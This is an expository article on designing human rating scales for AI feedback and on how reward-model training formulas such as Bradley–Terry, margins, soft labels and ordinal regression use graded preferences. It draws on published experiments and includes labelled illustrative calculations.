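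Several yes-or-no questions can also replace a scale. hamel.dev suggests checking whether an answer contains each of five expected facts, so that a score such as "4 out of 5" can show gradual improvement. The total is itself a graded scale, with six possible values and unusually clear grades. This works when someone can list the facts in advance, but less well for tasks like making a letter sound warmer.

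### How a forced spread creates false differences

A developer who gets too many 5s might tell raters to use every grade equally often. Suppose two out of ten answers are bad and the other eight are equally good. A careful rater would normally give the bad ones a 1 and the good ones a 5. A rater who must use each grade twice still gives the bad ones a 1, but has to spread the eight good ones across grades 2 to 5.

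The quota forces the rater to give different grades to the two answers in 24 of the 28 possible pairs of good answers, although all eight are equally good. The resulting histogram looks ideal, and entropy rises from 0.72 to 2.32 bits per rating. But the mutual information between grade and quality stays at 0.72 bits, so the added entropy is only noise.

Such noise can do harm when raters break ties by picking the longer or more neatly formatted answer. Collecting more ratings then makes that preference look firmer, and a reward model may learn it. If each rater instead breaks ties at random, the errors cancel out when many people rate the same answer. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, so raters do not inevitably break ties by length, though they could use other features instead.

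Quotas also make comparisons between batches misleading. If every answer in one batch is excellent, two of them must still get a 1. A developer who compares that batch with a worse one will underestimate the better model.

Forbidding ties in a comparison causes a milder version of the same problem. A rater who sees no difference has to pick one answer as better, although the option "slightly better" limits how large the false difference can look. Better labels avoid the problem because they change what a grade requires without fixing how many answers receive it, so if all ten answers meet the description of a 5, all ten can get a 5.

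### A redesigned helpfulness question

Suppose a developer asks annotators, "How helpful is this answer, from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful)?" and most of the grades are 5s. The developer reads a sample and finds that many of the 5s went to answers that were usable but had obvious weaknesses. A revised question could ask, "What would the person who asked be able to do with this answer?" and offer these grades:

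| Grade | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing useful, or the answer would set them back |
| 2 | Use a part of it, but they would need to find the main thing elsewhere |
| 3 | Use the main thing after correcting or adding something important |
| 4 | Use it as it is, though I can name a worthwhile improvement |
| 5 | Use it as it is, and I can't name a worthwhile improvement |

Raters now split the answers that used to get a 5 between the top two grades, based on a reason they can check. If they can't assess an answer, they can click a "can't judge" button. The form shows both answers to a prompt side by side, but raters grade each one separately and there is no quota for any grade, so two good answers can both get a 5. A question about factual errors appears on a different screen, since Novikova and colleagues found that people often agreed more when they judged one criterion at a time. Before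 starting, every annotator sees one example of a 3 and one of a 5.

#### The pilot

A pilot could use 600 prompts with two answers each. The developer randomly assigns 30 annotators to the old form and 30 to the new one, and each annotator grades both answers to 20 prompts. Near the end, each annotator rates four of these answers again, which gives 120 repeated ratings for each form. The software records how long every rating takes.

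The grades also need to be checked against an outside criterion. Five other people could choose the better of the two answers to each prompt, with the majority deciding the winner. For prompts with a practical result, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, a better check would be to have people use each answer and record whether they succeed, as Belz and Kow did with image descriptions.

For each form, the developer counts the pairs in which the higher grade went to the winner picked by the outside criterion, then subtracts the pairs in which it went to the loser. Ties count as zero. Random differences in grades also add nothing on average, because they favor the winner as often as the loser. The table shows made-up results for the old form and two possible results for the new one, assuming that the outside criterion picks a winner in every pair.

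| | Old form | New form, if it helps | New form, if it only spreads the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 360 | 180 | 180 |
| Higher grade to the winner | 192 | 315 | 282 |
| Higher grade to the loser | 48 | 105 | 138 |
| Right minus wrong | 144 | 210 | 144 |
| As a share of all 600 pairs | 24% | 35% | 24% |

Both versions of the new form produce the same number of ties, so the developer could not tell them apart by the spread of the grades. Accuracy among untied pairs would also be misleading. It falls from 80% to 75% even when the new form helps, because the newly separated pairs are harder.

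The 11-point improvement is about 2.8 times its standard error if the pairs are independent. But each annotator grades many pairs, so the real uncertainty is larger, and the developer should calculate it from differences between annotators. With only 200 pairs, an improvement of this size could easily be due to chance.

On this measure, the new form is worth using if each pair takes less than about 46% longer to rate. Above that, the developer could get the same benefit by collecting more ratings with the old form. Repeated ratings should also be at least as consistent as they were with the old form. If they are less consistent but the new form still agrees better with the outside criterion, the extra grades add both information and noise, and the developer could try merging the two grades that annotators most often confuse.

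Because the new form changes both the wording and the layout, a good result would not show which change was responsible. A third group of 30 annotators could use the old wording with the new side-by-side layout. If they do as well as the group with the new form, the developer can keep the old wording and change only the layout.

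## Training experiments: what reward models gain from grades

Better questions can get annotators to give finer grades, but those grades improve an AI system only if the training formula uses them, and the standard formula does not. Researchers have tried several ways to include preference strength, and the resulting reward models usually pick the better answer somewhat more often. The evidence comes from a few small datasets, and the experiments don't test what happens when raters push every preference to the ends of the scale.

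### Where developers drop the grades

Some of the open projects that Kagrecha and colleagues reviewed dropped every pair with a grade at or below a cut-off. They then binarised the remaining grades, so that every remaining pair counted equally.

For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators whether the preferred answer was significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded pairs rated at the lower two. Meta therefore used the grades to choose which pairs to train on, but not to weight them.

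Meta had used the grades more directly for Llama 2, by requiring a wider gap (a margin) between the reward model's scores for two responses when the preference was stronger. It reported in 2024 that it had removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the dataset grew. A developer with much less data might still benefit from a margin.

The number of pairs a cut-off removes also depends on how annotators use the scale, ranging from almost none if they call almost every winner "significantly better" to many if they mostly choose ratings near the middle. A similar rule would discard about 55% of the pairs in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 preference data, because their combined label is "slightly better" or no overall preference.

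### Five formulas applied to one pair

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently scores them $r_A$ and $r_B$, a difference of $s = r_A - r_B$. Training lowers the loss, which is large when the scores fit the label badly. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. It falls as $s$ grows, no matter how strongly the annotator prefers A.

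A margin $m$ changes this to $-\log \sigma(s - m)$, so A needs a bigger lead to reach the same loss. Llama 2's developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four levels. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the plain loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Multiplying by 3 has the same effect as showing the model the pair three times.

Soft labels turn each grade into a target percentage $p$. The loss is

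$$-p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-s)$$

and is lowest when the model gives A exactly a $p$ chance of winning. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of 95% for the strongest of four levels, then 85%, 75% and 65%.

Their own proposal is ordinal regression. It applies the threshold account of ratings to the annotator's judgement of A's lead, which includes some random error. If $\zeta_k$ and $\zeta_{k+1}$ are the lower and upper thresholds for grade $k$, then

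$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores, so nobody has to choose margins or percentages by hand.

The table shows how strongly each formula pushes the two scores apart. A negative number means training pulls them together. The ordinal regression thresholds are made up: 0.5 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

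| Formula | "Slightly better", A leads by 1 | "Much better", A leads by 1 | "Slightly better", A leads by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Loss multiplied by 1 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Soft label of 75% or 95% | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.23 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.89 |

The last column shows the main difference. When the model gives A a large lead but the annotator found A only slightly better, soft labels and ordinal regression reduce the lead, while the other three formulas keep increasing it slowly. For the highest grade, ordinal regression is the same as using a margin equal to the top threshold, so both give 0.88.

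None of these formulas helps if annotators choose only "much better", since every pair then has the same margin, multiplier or target. Ordinal regression with symmetrical thresholds becomes plain Bradley–Terry in this case, because with no labels between the two ends, it fits the data best when all its thresholds shrink to zero.

### Why finer labels should reduce overfitting

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* offers a theoretical reason to keep the grades. It gives each label a value $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better", and trains with the soft-label formula. The theory assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A:

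$$E[Z] = P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

Suppose 80% of people prefer A. Annotators with three labels meet the condition if 60% of them choose "better" and 40% choose "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Annotators with two labels meet it if 80% choose "better" and 20% choose "worse". Both sets of labels average 0.8, but the variance of a single label is 0.06 with three labels and 0.16 with two.

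Both sets of labels would lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but when data are limited, the noisier labels make overfitting more likely. The paper measures this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well a family of models can fit random noise, and proves that finer labels never increase it. The proof replaces each "same" with a coin toss between "better" and "worse", which produces a valid set of two-way labels with extra noise and no extra information. Meta's experience with the margin is also consistent with a benefit that shrinks as data accumulate, although the formulas differ.

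The condition is strict because it equates the strength of a preference with the proportion of people who share it. If everyone finds A slightly better and "slightly better" has a value of 0.75, then 100% of people prefer A but the average label is only 0.75, so the condition fails. It would hold if all the annotators exaggerated and chose the top label.

To deal with this, the paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Annotators would then have to estimate other people's opinions rather than report how strongly they feel, and the paper doesn't test whether they can make that estimate.

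### Experiments with simulated grades

The same paper tests the theory with labels from a large reward model instead of people. The researchers used this model's estimates of each answer's chance of winning to draw labels with two, three or five levels, in a way that met the condition. They then trained two small language models as reward models on these labels, with five runs for each kind.

The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better answer the higher score.

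| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The large model's exact estimates | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a third level, as in the efficiency figures for ratings. On new pairs from the training dataset, the difference between the best and worst labels was only about half a point.

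These results show what grades could contribute if they met the condition. They probably overstate the benefit of asking real annotators for grades, because the two-way labels were unusually noisy. When the large model gave A a 60% chance of winning, the two-way label was B 40% of the time. An annotator who reads both answers carefully might choose A more reliably. The large model also ranked first on RewardBench at the time, so the finer labels carried more information from a model that already did well on the test.

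A second experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768.

| Share of ties | Llama, new pairs from the same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, new pairs from the same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
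| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

The paper concludes that some ties improve learning, which is true for pairs from the same dataset, but the RewardBench results vary without a clear pattern. Ties had a much larger effect on overconfidence. The loss measured against the large model's estimates fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma when a quarter of the pairs were ties. Without ties, the formula always pushes the scores further apart, whereas a tie pulls them together.

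Replacing three quarters of the decisive pairs with ties did surprisingly little harm. A developer who already has ties would normally add them to the decisive pairs rather than replace any, which should work even better. But a model can't learn which answers are good from ties alone, because it can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

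Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and on the graded preferences for the same answers. All the models started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The ratings model learned to predict helpfulness grades from 0 to 4 by minimising squared errors. The table gives RewardBench scores, which average four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

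| Training data and formula | Trained from the language model | Trained further from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Preferences, plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Preferences, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Preferences, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference added 1.2 points when training started from the language model and 1.0 when it started from the ratings model. The first gain cut errors by about a seventh. The margin added nothing in the first case and 0.3 points in the second, so the choice of formula mattered as much as keeping the grades.

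Ratings and preferences worked about equally well when the formula used the strength of the preferences. Training on ratings first and preferences second worked better than training on either alone, which suggests that the two kinds of judgement contain partly different information. In early experiments, the researchers turned ratings into preferences by subtracting one answer's rating from the other's, but the resulting models were weaker.

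Multiplying the loss by strength raised the RewardBench score from 80.3 to 83.5 on harder chat and from 90.5 to 93.2 on safety, but lowered it from 97.9 to 96.0 on reasoning. For each formula, the researchers tried several learning rates and reported the version that scored highest on RewardBench. Choosing models by their test results tends to inflate scores, so a difference of a few tenths of a point, such as the 0.3-point gain from the margin, is weak evidence.

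A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. The same team trained language models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, using versions of the plain, margin and multiplied formulas. On AlpacaEval, a test of answers to everyday instructions, the models scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0 respectively, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, which has more difficult prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of almost 3 points. Including preference strength made no detectable difference on either test. The team also used its best reward model to improve a language model considerably, but did not repeat that training with a plain Bradley–Terry model.

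### How much do learned thresholds add?

Afsharrad and colleagues report larger gains from ordinal regression. After training on HelpSteer2, their symmetrical version made 282 errors on RewardBench, 35% fewer than the 433 made by plain Bradley–Terry. This is their only direct comparison with a formula that ignores strength, and it covers one base model and one training dataset.

The 282 errors are also hard to reconcile with the main results. They amount to 9.4% of the benchmark, but the main table reports an average score of 84.3% for the same method, base model and training data. The average gives equal weight to four categories of different sizes, so the two figures need not match exactly, but the category scores still imply a minimum of almost 400 errors. The comparison with plain Bradley–Terry therefore appears to use a different version of the model than the main results do.

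Ordinal regression may also have learned from more pairs. Its HelpSteer2 training set had 8,677 pairs, compared with the 6,766 that Wang and colleagues used after removing those with no overall preference. Ordinal regression can learn from those pairs because it has a separate range for ties. This is an advantage of the method, but it is separate from any gain from learning the difference between "slightly better" and "much better".

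The main results compare ordinal regression only with other formulas that use strength. They cover three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two training datasets and two benchmarks, giving 12 overall scores per method. The table gives plain averages of these scores.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times it had the best score, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
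| Loss multiplied by strength | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordinal regression, symmetrical thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Ordinal regression, separate thresholds for each side | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Penalty for every threshold on the wrong side | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

Symmetrical ordinal regression scores best on average, but it leads the next best method by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench. Each score comes from a single training run, and chance seems to move individual scores by more than these margins. In a later test with deliberately altered labels, the reasoning score fell from 80.4 with clean labels to 72.6 with three quarters of them altered, then rose to 88.1 with all of them altered. Adding errors is unlikely to have improved the model by 15 points, so much of that movement is probably due to chance.

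#### Smaller mistakes or smaller scores

The researchers also measured the score gap when a reward model rated the worse answer higher. The gap averaged 3.83 points for plain Bradley–Terry and 0.50 for ordinal regression, which they describe as an 87% reduction in error severity.

But the two models' scores may be on different scales. Ordinal regression penalizes large thresholds, because otherwise training could keep lowering the loss by multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number. This penalty also keeps the scores small, and the plain model has no similar limit. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same 87% reduction without changing which answer wins in any pair. A fairer test would compare each model's leads in the pairs it gets wrong with its leads in the pairs it gets right.

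#### Predicting the strength of a preference

The paper's introduction states that ordinal regression predicts about 85% of labels to within one level on unseen data. That figure comes from the HelpSteer3 validation data. On the 448 pairs in the HelpSteer2 test set, the model was within one level for 72.5% and exactly right for 29.7%.

If the test set has the same mix of labels as HelpSteer2 overall, always predicting "no preference" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The model has therefore learned something about preference strength, but less than one might conclude from the 85% alone.

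Comparison with always predicting "no preference" also undermines the evidence that thresholds must be learned during training. The researchers took reward models trained with the other three formulas and fitted thresholds to them afterwards. The best was within one level for only 48.7% of the test pairs, which is worse than the constant guess, so the fitted thresholds must have transferred badly to new data. One possible cause is overfitting. These models went through the training data five times, whereas Wang and colleagues stopped their Bradley–Terry models after one pass because further passes made them worse. Fitting the thresholds on pairs that the reward model had not seen might give a different result.

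#### Noisy labels and compressed labels

Two experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues come close to testing compression. In the first, they moved every label one level up or down at random, and the RewardBench average was 84.6, about the same as the 84.3 with clean labels. The researchers credit the learned thresholds for this stability, but a one-level move never reverses a preference. At most, it turns "slightly better" into a tie. The result could equally mean that RewardBench scores depend mostly on the direction of the preferences.

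The test moves labels both ways, so its errors also differ from those of an annotator with unusual thresholds. Someone who is too quick to say "much better", for example, errs in the same direction every time.

In the second test, the researchers replaced labels with random ones. The RewardBench average fell to 80.4 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 with half and 53.2 with all of them. Three in seven random labels favour the wrong answer, so this test not only removes information about how strong a preference is but also reverses some preferences.

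Neither test collapses the labels to the ends of the scale. A direct test would change every "slightly better" and "better" to "much better", keep directions and ties unchanged, and retrain with several random seeds. If accuracy stayed the same, compressing graded preferences would do little harm to reward models, at least as these benchmarks measure it.

### Correcting for differences between raters

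Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression that learns one set of thresholds for all annotators. It can adjust to a habit they all share, but not to one annotator who chooses "much better" far more often than the rest.

The simplest correction for individual raters is to standardise each rater's grades by subtracting that rater's average from each grade and dividing by their standard deviation. If one rater gives three answers a 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same answers a 1, 3 and 5, both sets become −1.2, 0 and 1.2.

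Standardising works less well for compressed ratings. Ana uses the whole scale, grading the five answers in the earlier example from 1 to 5, while Ben gives them one 4 and four 5s. Standardising turns Ana's 1 into −1.4 and Ben's 4 into −2, although both graded the same answer. It also turns all four of Ben's 5s into 0.5, so they remain tied. If he had given only 5s, his standard deviation would be zero and the calculation would be impossible.

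Estimating separate thresholds for each rater is more flexible. Each grade then corresponds to a range of possible qualities. If an answer has a quality of 5, Ana gives it a 3, which for her means a quality between 4 and 6. Carla, who uses only 1 and 5, gives it a 5, which for her means anything above 4.4. Together, their grades narrow the range to between 4.4 and 6. Ben's 5 means only that the quality is above 2, so it doesn't narrow the range further.

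Estimating every rater's thresholds requires many ratings from each person, and enough answers scored by several raters to distinguish a lenient rater from one who happened to receive good answers. A common compromise is to assume that each rater's thresholds are close to the group's unless the data clearly show otherwise.

### Learning how a panel's grades fit together

Kagrecha and colleagues tested a method that learns raters' habits without estimating thresholds. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand each used an 11-point scale to answer the same 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they would feel discussing politics at a family gathering. The researchers then used answers from up to 20 of the workers to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19.

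One method averaged the available answers and moved the result towards the typical distribution. The other trained a small neural network to predict from the individual answers. The table shows how many fewer people the network needed to match the accuracy of averaging. The last column shows the results for predicting only the share of people on each side of the scale, which is closer to what standard reward-model training uses.

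| Scale | Fewer people needed to predict all the answers | Fewer people needed to predict the share on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 6% | – |
| 5 points | 44% | 29% |
| 11 points | 54% | 36% |

Averaging ignores useful detail. For example, it estimates how many people will answer 2 or lower by counting how many of the available people did so, which treats a 2 the same as a −5. The network can learn that one worker routinely gives −5, while a −5 from another means most people will dislike the idea. With a two-point scale, it has almost nothing extra to learn, so compressed grades would remove much of the advantage of this correction, even if the form still offered 11 points.

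Training the network requires additional grades. In the researchers' example, a developer wants 20 people to grade each of 10,000 items on a five-point scale, which takes 200,000 grades. With the network, 14 people per item are enough, but the developer also needs 20 more people to grade 1,000 of the items. The total is 160,000 grades, or 20% fewer.

In AI feedback, by contrast, thousands of annotators may each grade a different small set of answers, so most combinations of rater and item have no grade. The researchers did not test how well their method handles such sparse data. They also created the two-point and five-point data by merging answers from the 11-point scale, so the experiment does not show how people would have answered on the shorter scales.

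### What corrections cannot restore

None of these corrections can distinguish between the four answers Ben graded 5 using his grades alone. A reward model may still learn to score those answers differently if other people have graded similar answers more finely, but the differences come from the other raters. If they disagree with Ben about what makes an answer good, the scores will reflect their view instead of his.

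If every rater gives the top grade to anything acceptable, and their grades vary too little for averaging to help, the developer needs to ask them a new question or find other evidence of how strong their preferences were.

The time people take to choose is one kind of evidence of how strongly they prefer an option. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a choice made in 8 seconds may reflect a stronger preference than one made in 40. The software can record this difference even if the annotator clicks "much better" both times.

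Response time also depends on factors such as answer length and the annotator's reading speed. *ResponseRank* uses clues such as response times and agreement between annotators to rank comparisons by strength of preference, but it compares these clues only within groups of similar comparisons. This avoids treating every choice between two long essays as a weak preference. It would not help if an annotator clicked at random, because the fast choices would still look like strong preferences.

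Agreement is a more familiar clue, but it requires several people to judge each pair. If three people each choose between responses A and B, the share who choose A is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the annotators are a random sample, these shares also meet the condition in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, and nobody has to guess what other people think. A developer can therefore get a four-level label from people who record only which response they prefer, although the label still doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers it.
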